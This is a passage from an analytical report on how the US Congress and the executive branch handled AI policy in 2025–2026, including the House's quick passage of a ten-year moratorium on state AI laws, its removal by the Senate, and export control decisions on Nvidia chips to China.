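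The roundtable covered both small and enormous questions, with no sign that the small ones kept members from discussing the others. But a committee that covers data leaks, pornography, war and human extinction in one sitting cannot examine any of them in depth. The roundtable also would not appear in the Congressional Research Service's hearing counts. Representative Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told participants that he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place.

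### What the transcript datasets can measure

Researchers could analyze what people said in hearings instead of the hearings' titles. Two large collections of transcripts make this possible for earlier years, but neither covers much of the relevant period.

Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, split the transcripts of 16,130 hearings into more than three million utterances and used software to label questions and answers. In a check of 800 utterances, the software told questions from answers correctly 87% of the time. The collection runs from the 108th Congress, which began in 2003, to the 117th, but it includes only transcripts available by April 2022, so it contains nothing from after ChatGPT's release. It is best suited to studying how members ask questions. From the wording of a question alone, a model could identify the questioner's party 59% of the time, eight percentage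 points better than always guessing the more common party.

*CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with records of 32,697 hearings from January 1997 to January 2024. Each record can include the title, date, committee, witnesses and the numbers of any bills mentioned. To test the collection, the researchers labeled 1,000 sentences from House Energy and Commerce Committee hearings by their attitude to fossil fuels, then trained a model to label the rest. The same method could estimate how much of each AI hearing concerned deepfakes, China or loss of control. But few transcripts from 2023 were available when the researchers collected the data, because official transcripts can take from two months to two years to appear. The Energy and Commerce Committee's transcripts for 2021 and 2022 were all missing.

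A newer database from Capitol Labs may close the gap. It draws on committee videos, according to Congressional Data Coalition's *Maker Space*, so researchers need not wait for the official text. They could use it to measure how many minutes members gave to each AI subject from 2023 to 2026. Even perfect transcripts of every hearing would not show whether the discussion changed a law, but the bill numbers in CoCoHD would let researchers separate hearings tied to particular legislation from general discussions.

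### Subjects heard and laws enacted

Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related laws that the United States enacted between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country. It counts a large package with several AI provisions as one law, and it warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. Its example of a U.S. law from 2025 is the Take It Down Act.

Hearings were not a reliable guide to AI legislation. Deepfakes led to the best-known AI law of the period, though no hearing in the table above was devoted to them. The law's only House hearing took place one day after the tracker's first entry, but it covered online harms in general and is not on the list. General AI governance had more witnesses than any other subject between 2017 and 2025, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in those years.

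Agreement among members explains this better than the attention they pay to each question. Almost no one in Congress defends sexual deepfakes, while members disagree about how to regulate frontier models, whether to override state laws, and who should be liable for harm. *AI Trends for 2026*, a forecast by the law firm MoFo Tech, predicted that Congress would turn to narrow bills and investigations of companies because it could not agree on comprehensive legislation. By then the Senate had also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The R Street Institute thought narrow measures had the best chance of passing, since large data privacy bills had repeatedly failed because members tried to settle too much in them.

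The hearing record therefore gives little support to the complaint that small AI questions take up most of Congress's time. Members held more hearings on China and on work than on chatbots, and they asked about superhuman AI in public, sometimes with considerable understanding. The record gives more support to the complaint that large questions get little scrutiny. On the largest questions, members mostly questioned witnesses without a bill to consider, while a narrow bill on deepfakes went through committee and became law. But that bill's wording was already fixed when it reached its House markup, so a narrow subject did not guarantee close examination.

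## How did a ten-year ban on state AI laws pass the House with so little examination?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The ban, or moratorium, was one clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the reconciliation bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. The House voted less than eleven days after the clause was published.

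### What the clause would have done

The first version of the ban barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Route Fifty's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*. The last category includes software that helps decide who gets a job or housing. Because the ban applied to enforcement, it would have covered existing laws as well as new ones. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* that half the states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns, most of them less than a year old. Daniel Pietragallo, a former lawyer for the state of Colorado, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the state would be unable to enforce its new AI act and parts of its privacy law.

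Members disagreed about how far the clause went. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who supported it, said states could still use general laws against fraud and deception as long as those laws did not target AI.

The ban's supporters had a serious case. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, and a start-up would find it harder than a large company to follow fifty sets of rules. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had signed his state's AI act a year earlier but supported a moratorium, though his spokesman said he would prefer one lasting two to four years. Opponents replied that Congress had no national law ready to replace the state ones. Both sides could agree that the stakes were high, since the clause would have decided who could regulate AI in the United States for the next ten years.

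### Eleven days in May

*US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) traces the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024. On May 8, 2025, Senator Cruz ended the "Winning the AI Race" hearing by asking four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period for the states. One of them, Sam Altman, was "not sure what a 10-year learning period means", but he liked the idea of a single, light-touch federal approach.

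House committees had also held AI hearings that spring, including the Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on innovation and competition, and the Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), on AI and energy. Neither title mentions state law. The House held no hearing on the clause before the committee voted on it.

Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text late on Sunday, May 11. His staff's 16-page guide for members, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025), covered the ban in one sentence on page nine, just after a $500 million program to install AI in federal computer systems. IAPP's Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, whom Hendrix quotes, thought Republicans were preparing to argue that the ban belonged in a budget bill because conflicting state laws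 might slow the spread of the AI systems that the program would buy.

The markup began at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, May 13. Protesters interrupted it, and the fight over proposed Medicaid cuts dominated the session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Protesters Disrupt House Markup of Budget Bill Addressing Spectrum, AI* (2025). When members debated the ban, Representative Kathy Castor called it a "shocking surprise addition" and read out letters from groups that opposed it. Obernolte answered that Congress should write the rules itself and said, "No one wants this to go on for ten years." Representative Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the clause, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The amendment failed 24 to 29. Early on Wednesday, the committee voted 29 to 24 to approve the communications part of the bill, which contained the ban.

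The House Energy and Commerce Committee's official record, *Full Committee Markup* (2025), lists three amendments to the communications part of the bill and 22 to the health part. Democrats offered 30 amendments across the bill's four parts, and the committee adopted none.

On Friday, May 16, the Budget Committee voted down the combined bill. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Summary of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Reconciliation Provisions* (2025) described the committee's vote as a usually uncontroversial step and predicted that the defeat would lead to changes mainly to Medicaid. The same day, dozens of state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the AI ban. The Budget Committee met again at 10 p.m. on Sunday and approved the bill with four members abstaining, according to Hill Heat's *Markup of 2025 Budget Reconciliation Omnibus, Reconvened* (2025).

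A subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on the morning of Wednesday, May 21, a week after the markup. The witnesses disagreed sharply about the ban, as the transcript shows (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). Thierer urged Congress to adopt a moratorium, while Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said it would "set the clock back". A colleague read a statement from Pallone, who had spent the night in the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate on the House floor. The statement pointed out that the House's own AI task force had advised Congress to study preemption, and to define its scope precisely if it went ahead. The hearing lasted two and a half hours, according to News From The States, but the subcommittee could no longer change the clause.

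The Rules Committee could still change the ban, and House leaders used that stage to narrow it. They exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties and limited the ban to AI systems that had entered interstate commerce. A spokesperson for Energy and Commerce told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. But the Rules Committee also defeated an amendment by Representative Luz Rivas to remove the ban, so the full House never voted on it separately.

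Republican leaders had already arranged for the House to take up the committee's terms for considering the bill on the same day the committee reported them (Congressional Record, May 20, 2025). They called up those terms at 11:50 p.m. on May 21. The terms treated the latest text as already adopted and read, and allowed two hours of debate and no amendments (Congressional Record). The bill reached the floor shortly before 3 a.m. Pallone spoke around 4:30 and spent his two minutes on Medicaid, Medicare and health insurance (Congressional Record). The House passed the bill 215 to 214.

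Parkinson's committee neglected a large question for a small one, but here the AI clause got less attention than another large question, health coverage. Pallone told the House that at least 13.7 million people would lose coverage. That was a reasonable choice for an opponent with two minutes to speak, and losing coverage is also far easier to picture than preemption. Both subjects had to share the same few minutes because they were in one bill. Separate bills could have allowed each its own hearing and debate.

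### What members knew

On June 3, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there", according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. She called the ban a violation of states' rights and promised to oppose the bill if it came back with the clause. The bill had passed by one vote, so it would have failed if Greene had voted no and nobody else had changed sides. If leaders had known of her objection before the vote, they might have dropped the clause or found another vote.

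Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska had made a similar admission at a town hall a week earlier, but about a section that would have limited judges' power to enforce contempt orders. His remark supports the general complaint that members voted on text they did not know, but it is not evidence about the AI clause.

Greene's statement shows that one member missed the clause, and nobody knows how many of the other 214 supporters also missed it. The clause was public. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislatures run by both parties, had opposed it in writing on the day the markup began. According to the Congressional Record, a member told the House on May 21 that a ten-year block on state AI regulation was "tucked into this bill". Representative Morgan Griffith said on the floor that night that he had read the whole bill, including its last-minute changes, so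 it was possible to read it all.

### Text, timing and packaging

In *Legislating in the Dark* (2015), the political scientist James Curry argues that party leaders and committee chairs gain power from knowing what is in a bill when most members have no time to find out. Leaders can increase this advantage by withholding the text, calling votes at short notice and using complicated language. Members then rely on leaders to tell them what a bill does. Curry's account, which draws on interviews with members and staff, fits the House's handling of the reconciliation bill well. Leaders released the first text less than two days before the markup and brought a revised bill of more than 1,000 pages to the floor overnight.

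Lack of information cannot explain the committee's vote, though. The Republicans on Energy and Commerce had heard Castor read the letters and had voted directly on removing the clause, and their side still won with 29 votes. Some agreed with the ban, and others may have disliked it but not enough to break with their party on a bill they wanted.

Because the ban was in the same bill as the tax cuts, a House Republican who knew about it and opposed it could stop it on the floor only by voting against the tax cuts as well. Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001) finds that leaders use omnibus bills, which combine measures on many subjects, to pass proposals that might fail on their own. A minimum reading period might have helped Greene, but members who already knew about the ban needed a separate vote on it, which a single-subject rule might have provided.

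Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people exercise power when they win a vote and also, less visibly, when they keep a question from coming up for decision. They later called the second a "nondecision". The defeat of Rivas's amendment in the Rules Committee looks like an example, because it meant the full House did not have to say whether it wanted the ban. The ban would have had a similar effect in the states, where legislators would have had little reason to debate AI laws they could not enforce.

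Nondecisions are hard to prove, since a question may be missing from an agenda because nobody cares about it. Rivas's amendment rules out that explanation here, but it does not show that leaders were trying to avoid a vote on AI in particular. They closed the whole bill to floor amendments, and Representative Maxwell Frost complained that night that they had also refused a vote on his amendment about gun silencers. More likely, they wanted to protect the agreement on taxes and Medicaid, and blocking amendments to the whole bill also blocked changes to the AI clause.

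### The case for bundling

A package lets members accept provisions they dislike in return for ones they want. If the House voted on each part separately, one majority might remove the spending cuts and another the tax breaks, until too few members supported what was left. Leaders with a margin of one vote have good reason to fear this. In *What Is Regular Order Worth?* (2020), Curry and Frances Lee report that many members and staff they interviewed saw negotiations run by leaders as a practical way to pass bills.

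The moratorium is a poor example of this defense, because the bargain did not depend on it. After the Senate removed the clause, the House approved the bill 218 to 214, a wider margin than in May, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The Senate had also changed other parts of the bill, so the two votes are not strictly comparable.

Supporters had a different reason to put the ban in this bill. Outside reconciliation, it would probably have needed 60 Senate votes to end debate. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the ban the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers also backed it. Bundling can help pass a good measure that a minority is blocking, but it can just as easily help pass one that would lose a vote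 on its own.

### How the Senate removed the clause

Many people expected the Senate to remove the ban under the Byrd rule. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, thought the clause sounded like "a policy change" and was unlikely to survive. Caldwell (2025) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill* that Greene had also heard the Senate might take it out. Such an expectation can weaken scrutiny in the House, since members have less reason to fight over a clause they think the Senate will remove.

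Senator Cruz rewrote the clause to help it comply with the Senate's budget rules. Under his version, which the Senate Commerce Committee published on June 5, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal broadband money would have to stop regulating AI. The clause was still in the bill when the Senate began voting on amendments at the end of June.

State officials and advocacy groups had first objected to the clause weeks earlier. This was a case of fire-alarm oversight, which starts when someone outside the legislature complains. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, took up their objection in the week of the House vote. Her state had a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she told a hearing on deepfakes that Congress should not suspend such laws before it had passed its own. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Ed Markey, a Democrat,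 both said they would try to remove the clause. Greene spoke out later than any of them, but Caldwell reported that senators examined the clause more closely afterward.

Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years. On Monday she abandoned the deal, saying that the new wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*). She then joined Markey, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins on an amendment to remove the ban (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)). Some other Republicans thought their states had useful AI laws, and some worried about the broadband grants (Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025)).

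The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. That count exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban. Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it, as did Mike Rounds and Bernie Moreno, who had spoken in favor of it in June. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Once Blackburn had left the deal and the ban was going to lose, its supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote for it.

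### Did scrutiny fail, or did it work?

One interpretation is that the House failed to do its job. Outside two committees, no House member voted on the ban separately, and the only House hearing on it took place when the committee holding the hearing could no longer change the text. Another is that scrutiny worked as intended under the Constitution, because a second chamber could correct the first. The Senate had almost six weeks to consider the ban, and its reconciliation rules let senators force votes on amendments. The states used that time to organize.

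The House examined the clause poorly, but Congress as a whole still caught it. The Senate may not catch the next hidden clause. If Blackburn had kept to her weekend agreement, a five-year version might well have become law. When senators adopted her amendment, they had taken at least 45 votes in that session, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and had adopted no other amendment. Many of the others may have deserved to fail, so this record does not measure how much the Senate missed, but it does show that removing anything from the bill was difficult.

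The ban also had unusually powerful opponents. It threatened the authority of every state legislature and attorney general, Republican and Democratic, and they had lawyers to read the text and senators who would take their calls. A clause that harms people with no such representatives could pass both chambers without anyone objecting.

### Later attempts

Preemption soon returned as the subject of a House Judiciary Committee hearing on September 18, 2025, *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). Its full title presented the choice as a nationwide strategy or "Californication". In November, Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill. They gave up after objections from both parties, and the final text left it out.

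On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He told his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Cruz had tried to use broadband money against state AI laws in June, and the Senate had removed his clause 99 to 1, but the executive order let Trump try again without a vote in Congress.

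## Which large AI decisions are made without a vote or a hearing?

The executive branch made many AI decisions in 2025 and 2026 under powers it already had, including Trump's order on state AI laws. Officials also loosened export controls on chips, signed agreements with AI companies and shortened the review of data centers without a new vote in Congress. Several of these decisions were fast-tracked approvals, meaning permissions, licenses, contracts or clearances that officials grant by a shortened procedure.

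Congress delegated most of these powers on purpose, and few people would want legislators to vote on every shipment of chips. But members learned of several large decisions late.

### A rule suspended by press release

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and planned to repeal and replace it.

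The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to both chambers of Congress before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule under a procedure that lets a minority of senators force the question out of committee. Commerce never sent Congress the press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, in November 2025 whether the press release counted as a rule.

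GAO answered on May 12, 2026, a day short of a year after the announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), it agreed with Commerce that the planned repeal was not yet a final decision, because the department had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. GAO rejected Commerce's argument that the instruction not to enforce the rule merely told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion. An agency can use that discretion to leave a particular company alone, but Commerce had excused everyone, and the rule's licensing requirements had stopped working in practice. GAO concluded that the press release was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it.

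Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record on May 18, as congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026) shows. By Senate custom, that step opens the period for a vote of disapproval. Disapproval would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, so it would probably have failed in 2025 as well. But because the notice was missing, opponents lost the chance for a debate and a recorded vote while companies were still deciding how to respond.

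Pillsbury advises exporters that the Diffusion Rule is still formally in force and that the government has five years to bring cases for violations. A company that relied on the press release therefore has to judge its own legal risk.

The announcement may also have caused confusion about an older rule. Quartz (2026) reported on concerns that Chinese AI companies had acquired advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licenses. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued guidance that such sales needed a license. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traces this requirement to 2023, and the bureau maintains that the requirement had applied throughout. If companies misunderstood the rule, a public comment period in 2025 might have revealed this a year earlier.

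### The H200 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licenses to send such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review and took effect on January 15, the day it was published.

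The new policy covers chips below set limits on processing performance and on how fast they can move data to and from memory. To qualify, an exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. Shipments of a chip to China also cannot exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have sought licenses to send up to 500,000 to China.

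Few members of Congress could have drafted conditions this detailed. But the bureau didn't have to show a draft to anyone outside the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duties to propose a rule, invite public comments and wait before putting the rule into effect. Congress passed that act as part of the annual defense authorization, a must-pass bill.

The exemption makes most sense for new restrictions. If the government announces in January that it will ban a chip in April, buyers have three months to stock up. That argument does not apply to a rule that permits sales, since buyers who hear of it early can only wait. Trump had also announced the policy 38 days before the rule appeared. That was long enough for a 30-day comment period, although officials would have needed more time to read and answer the comments.

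The bureau expected the rule to generate about 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 additional hours of paperwork, but the rule includes no comparable estimate of how much computing power China would gain. Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. He may be right, but a hearing with outside experts could have tested that claim before the rule took effect.

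The fee raised a separate legal question, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* examined the legal basis for the arrangement in March 2026, more than three months after Trump announced it.

House members reacted quickly even though they had no formal part in the decision. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reported concern that the sales would help China, especially if the bureau did not enforce its reviews strictly. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 19. The bill would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After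 Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

The committee also questioned officials before any H200s had reached China. On February 24, 2026, David Peters, who leads export enforcement at Commerce, told members that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The rule was in force by then, but members could still press the department over licenses it had not yet granted. Kessler appeared before the same committee in July, when Commerce was issuing licenses for sales to specific Chinese companies, according to the news site Forkast.

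### Contracts and permits

In June and July 2025, the Defense Department announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop AI for national security, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "other transaction" agreements for prototypes. Congress has exempted such agreements from most procurement regulations, partly to attract technology companies that avoid ordinary defense contracts. The department must notify the defense committees in advance only when a prototype agreement is expected to exceed $500 million.

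The four agreements together could cost $800 million, but each one was well below the dollar threshold. There is an innocent explanation, since the department was trying out four competing suppliers and $200 million is a small sum in a defense budget. But a dollar threshold is a poor guide to the stakes here, because the choice of models could affect how the military analyzes intelligence or plans operations.

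On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, aimed at AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. He told agencies to look for "categorical exclusions", which spare whole types of project from a detailed environmental review. An exclusion can save a developer months or years, but it can also remove the public document from which residents and their representatives would have learned about a project's effects. State and local officials can still examine projects that need their permits.

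| Decision | Who decided, and under what power | What shortened the procedure | Notice to Congress | Review in Congress | Money or scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Commerce, under its export control powers | A press release instead of a new rule | Not submitted, though GAO found that the law required it | GAO decision a year later | Exports of advanced chips and model weights |
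| Agreements with four AI companies, June–July 2025 | Defense Department, under its procurement powers | Exemption of prototype agreements from most procurement regulations | Required in advance only above $500 million | No hearing required | Up to $200 million each |
| Faster data center permits, July 2025 | The president, using existing environmental and permitting laws | Exclusions from detailed environmental review | None required for the order | Senate hearing on the wider AI plan seven weeks later | Data centers needing over 100 megawatts |
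| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Commerce, under the Export Control Reform Act | No draft, comment period or delay | Public announcement 38 days earlier | House hearing in February, before any sales | Up to half of each chip's US shipments |

### The case for speed, and its cost

Officials have good reasons to act without a vote or a hearing. Chip companies release new generations every year or two, so a control that takes eighteen months to write may cover chips that few buyers still want. Some of the evidence is classified, and some is companies' confidential sales figures. The work also needs specialists, and the executive branch has more of them than Congress does. A government competing or negotiating with China may also not want to explain its position in public first.

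But decisions are harder to reverse when they are reviewed late. Congress cannot recall chips that have already reached China, though it can stop later shipments. A finished data center has customers, workers and creditors who would lose money if an inquiry went against it. A military unit that has built its software around one company's model has a reason to keep the contract. When members review such a decision a year later, the choice that would have been better at the start may be too expensive, and correcting an error that one hearing could have prevented may require a new law.

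Frequent changes make the problem worse. On November 10, 2025, the bureau suspended for a year export control amendments it had issued less than six weeks earlier, according to the Federal Register (2025). In February 2026, Commerce sent a draft rule on global chip exports for White House review under the label "AI Action Plan Implementation". It withdrew the draft about two weeks later in a posting on a regulatory website, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule*. A committee that had scheduled a hearing on either text might have found that it no longer applied. Quick reversals can also be a sign that officials are correcting mistakes, which is one purpose of scrutiny, but they make the policy hard for anyone outside the department to follow.

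### Questioning the president's science adviser

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, on the same day as the data center order. The plan covers research, regulation, energy, exports and much else. On September 10, a Senate Commerce subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who had helped produce the plan. The hearing was the subcommittee's first in a Congress that had begun eight months earlier. *AI've Got a Plan* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), the hearing transcript, lists fifteen senators as present.

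The chair, Senator Ted Budd, opened by saying he was "very excited" about the plan and asked how Congress could remove obstacles for the industry. He wanted broader permitting reform so that energy shortages would not hold back AI. Senator Tammy Baldwin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, spent much of her opening statement on the administration's cuts to science, including $8.9 billion in canceled medical research grants. She argued that the country could not lead in AI while cutting the research and training behind it. Senator Maria Cantwell raised the power needs of data centers and called for a "tech-NATO" of allied countries that would set common standards.

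Cruz, who chairs the full committee, released his own legislative framework at the hearing. He also announced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations if they took responsibility for reducing risks to health and consumers. The hearing therefore gave Congress a proposal to debate, and five senators sent Kratsios written questions afterward.

The session gave the plan itself limited scrutiny. Kratsios was the only witness, so senators had nobody else who could dispute his account, and the White House had already adopted the plan. The subjects also ranged so widely that none could get much time. The hearing was better timed for the parts that needed legislation, since members could still choose any course on those. Cruz noted Kratsios's own view that the executive branch could do only so much without Congress.

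### The chip decision that nobody published

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee are mainly responsible for overseeing export controls. Through most of 2026, their public disputes with the administration were about which chips it should let China buy. In September, while Trump was meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Senate Democrats held a news conference on the same subject, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The news conference could put pressure on Trump, but it did not require him to answer questions.

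A less visible decision concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site the next month. The department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American technology, until November 23, 2026. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

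A delay like this is especially hard for Congress to examine because Commerce publishes a notice when it blacklists a company but not when it decides to wait. Waiting can be sensible, since listing a company too early may alert suspects or punish a legitimate business. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had agreed on listing Megaspeed, and that Commerce "has the pen". Committees could have asked about the disagreement months earlier if they had known of it.

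Members of Congress gave the matter serious attention that November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over his relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, who was suspected of having ties to Chinese intelligence. *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify* (Pringle, 2026) reported that the committee threatened to subpoena both Huang and Lutnick, the commerce secretary. House members questioned Huang privately for more than 11 hours, and two days later, on December 3, he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that his company had followed the rules.

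This was serious oversight by members of both parties. At the same session, the committee authorized its Republican chair, Senator Tim Scott, to subpoena Lutnick if he failed to testify on December 17, and nobody audibly objected. Lotz and Pantazi (2026) report this in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* and call the scandal one of the few issues on which congressional Republicans had broadly defied Trump.

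Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, also said that Nvidia's general counsel had testified the day before to having direct access to shape export control rules before Commerce issued them. Kim added that the lawyer had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Kim was summarizing closed testimony, and agencies have good reason to ask a manufacturer whether a technical limit makes sense. If his summary is accurate, though, companies subject to the rules and some of their Chinese customers could read and influence drafts that the public never saw.

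### Chip controls in the defense bill

Members who wanted tighter controls tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defense authorization in 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it. They tried again in July 2026 with three measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as an escalation of the US-China technology rivalry.

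*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale to China, for at least 18 months, of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls.

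The stakes are high for companies as well as for national security. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there but still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

On December 3, Scott agreed to let the three measures into the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he had not signaled support for them before. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval the sponsors needed. As of December 4, neither chamber had voted on the combined defense text, and negotiators had not published it, though Bloomberg had reported that they might do so within days.

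Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, so senators questioned the most important witness on chip exports after their chair had settled the committee's position on the bill. They could still use Huang's answers when they voted on the defense package.

The House Armed Services Committee, which wrote the House version of that package, had finished its own debate in June. It spent 14 hours on a $1.15 trillion bill (Washington Examiner, *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate*, 2026). That is about $1.4 billion a minute, compared with $4 million a minute for Parkinson's committee and its reactor. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of a defense bill continues existing programs and subcommittees work on it beforehand. Still, it suggests that the committee could have given little time to chip exports.

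Congress has examined these measures much more closely than the House examined the moratorium on state AI laws. Mast introduced the Overwatch Act almost a year before Scott's decision, so companies, officials and members had time to read it and object. In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill on remote access to chips by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted that the administration had reopened chip sales in the same month that Congress was considering tighter limits on remote access, which sent mixed signals about American policy.

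But negotiators kept changing the text. One version of the MATCH Act would have banned servicing restricted machines in China, while a later one would let companies like ASML ask for American permission. The softer wording may be wiser because it could make allied governments more willing to cooperate. Members outside the negotiations will have to judge both this wording and the Overwatch Act's 30-day review as a few lines in the defense bill. The review would give members their first formal chance to stop a chip license before Commerce grants it.

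## Why does attention to AI come in bursts?

In June 2025, at the House hearing on competition with China, members of Congress heard testimony about losing control of AI. Then, in a single week of September 2026, just before the House was due to leave for a six-week recess, members of both parties called for votes on bills to deal with that danger. Political scientists have found similar bursts of attention to subjects unrelated to technology. Their two main explanations are the difficulty of getting a legislature to act and politicians' habit of copying each other.

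### Scarce attention

Congress rarely lacks information. Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, point out that interest groups, think tanks and agencies compete to supply it, because a group that withholds its report lets its rivals inform Congress instead. But members don't have time to take it all in. People can consider only a few things at once, a limit known as bounded attention, so they follow some signals and ignore the rest.

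A legislature can handle many routine matters at once by dividing them among committees. But important questions go to a few leaders, who have to take them one after another (Walgrave and Vliegenthart, 2010, *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*).

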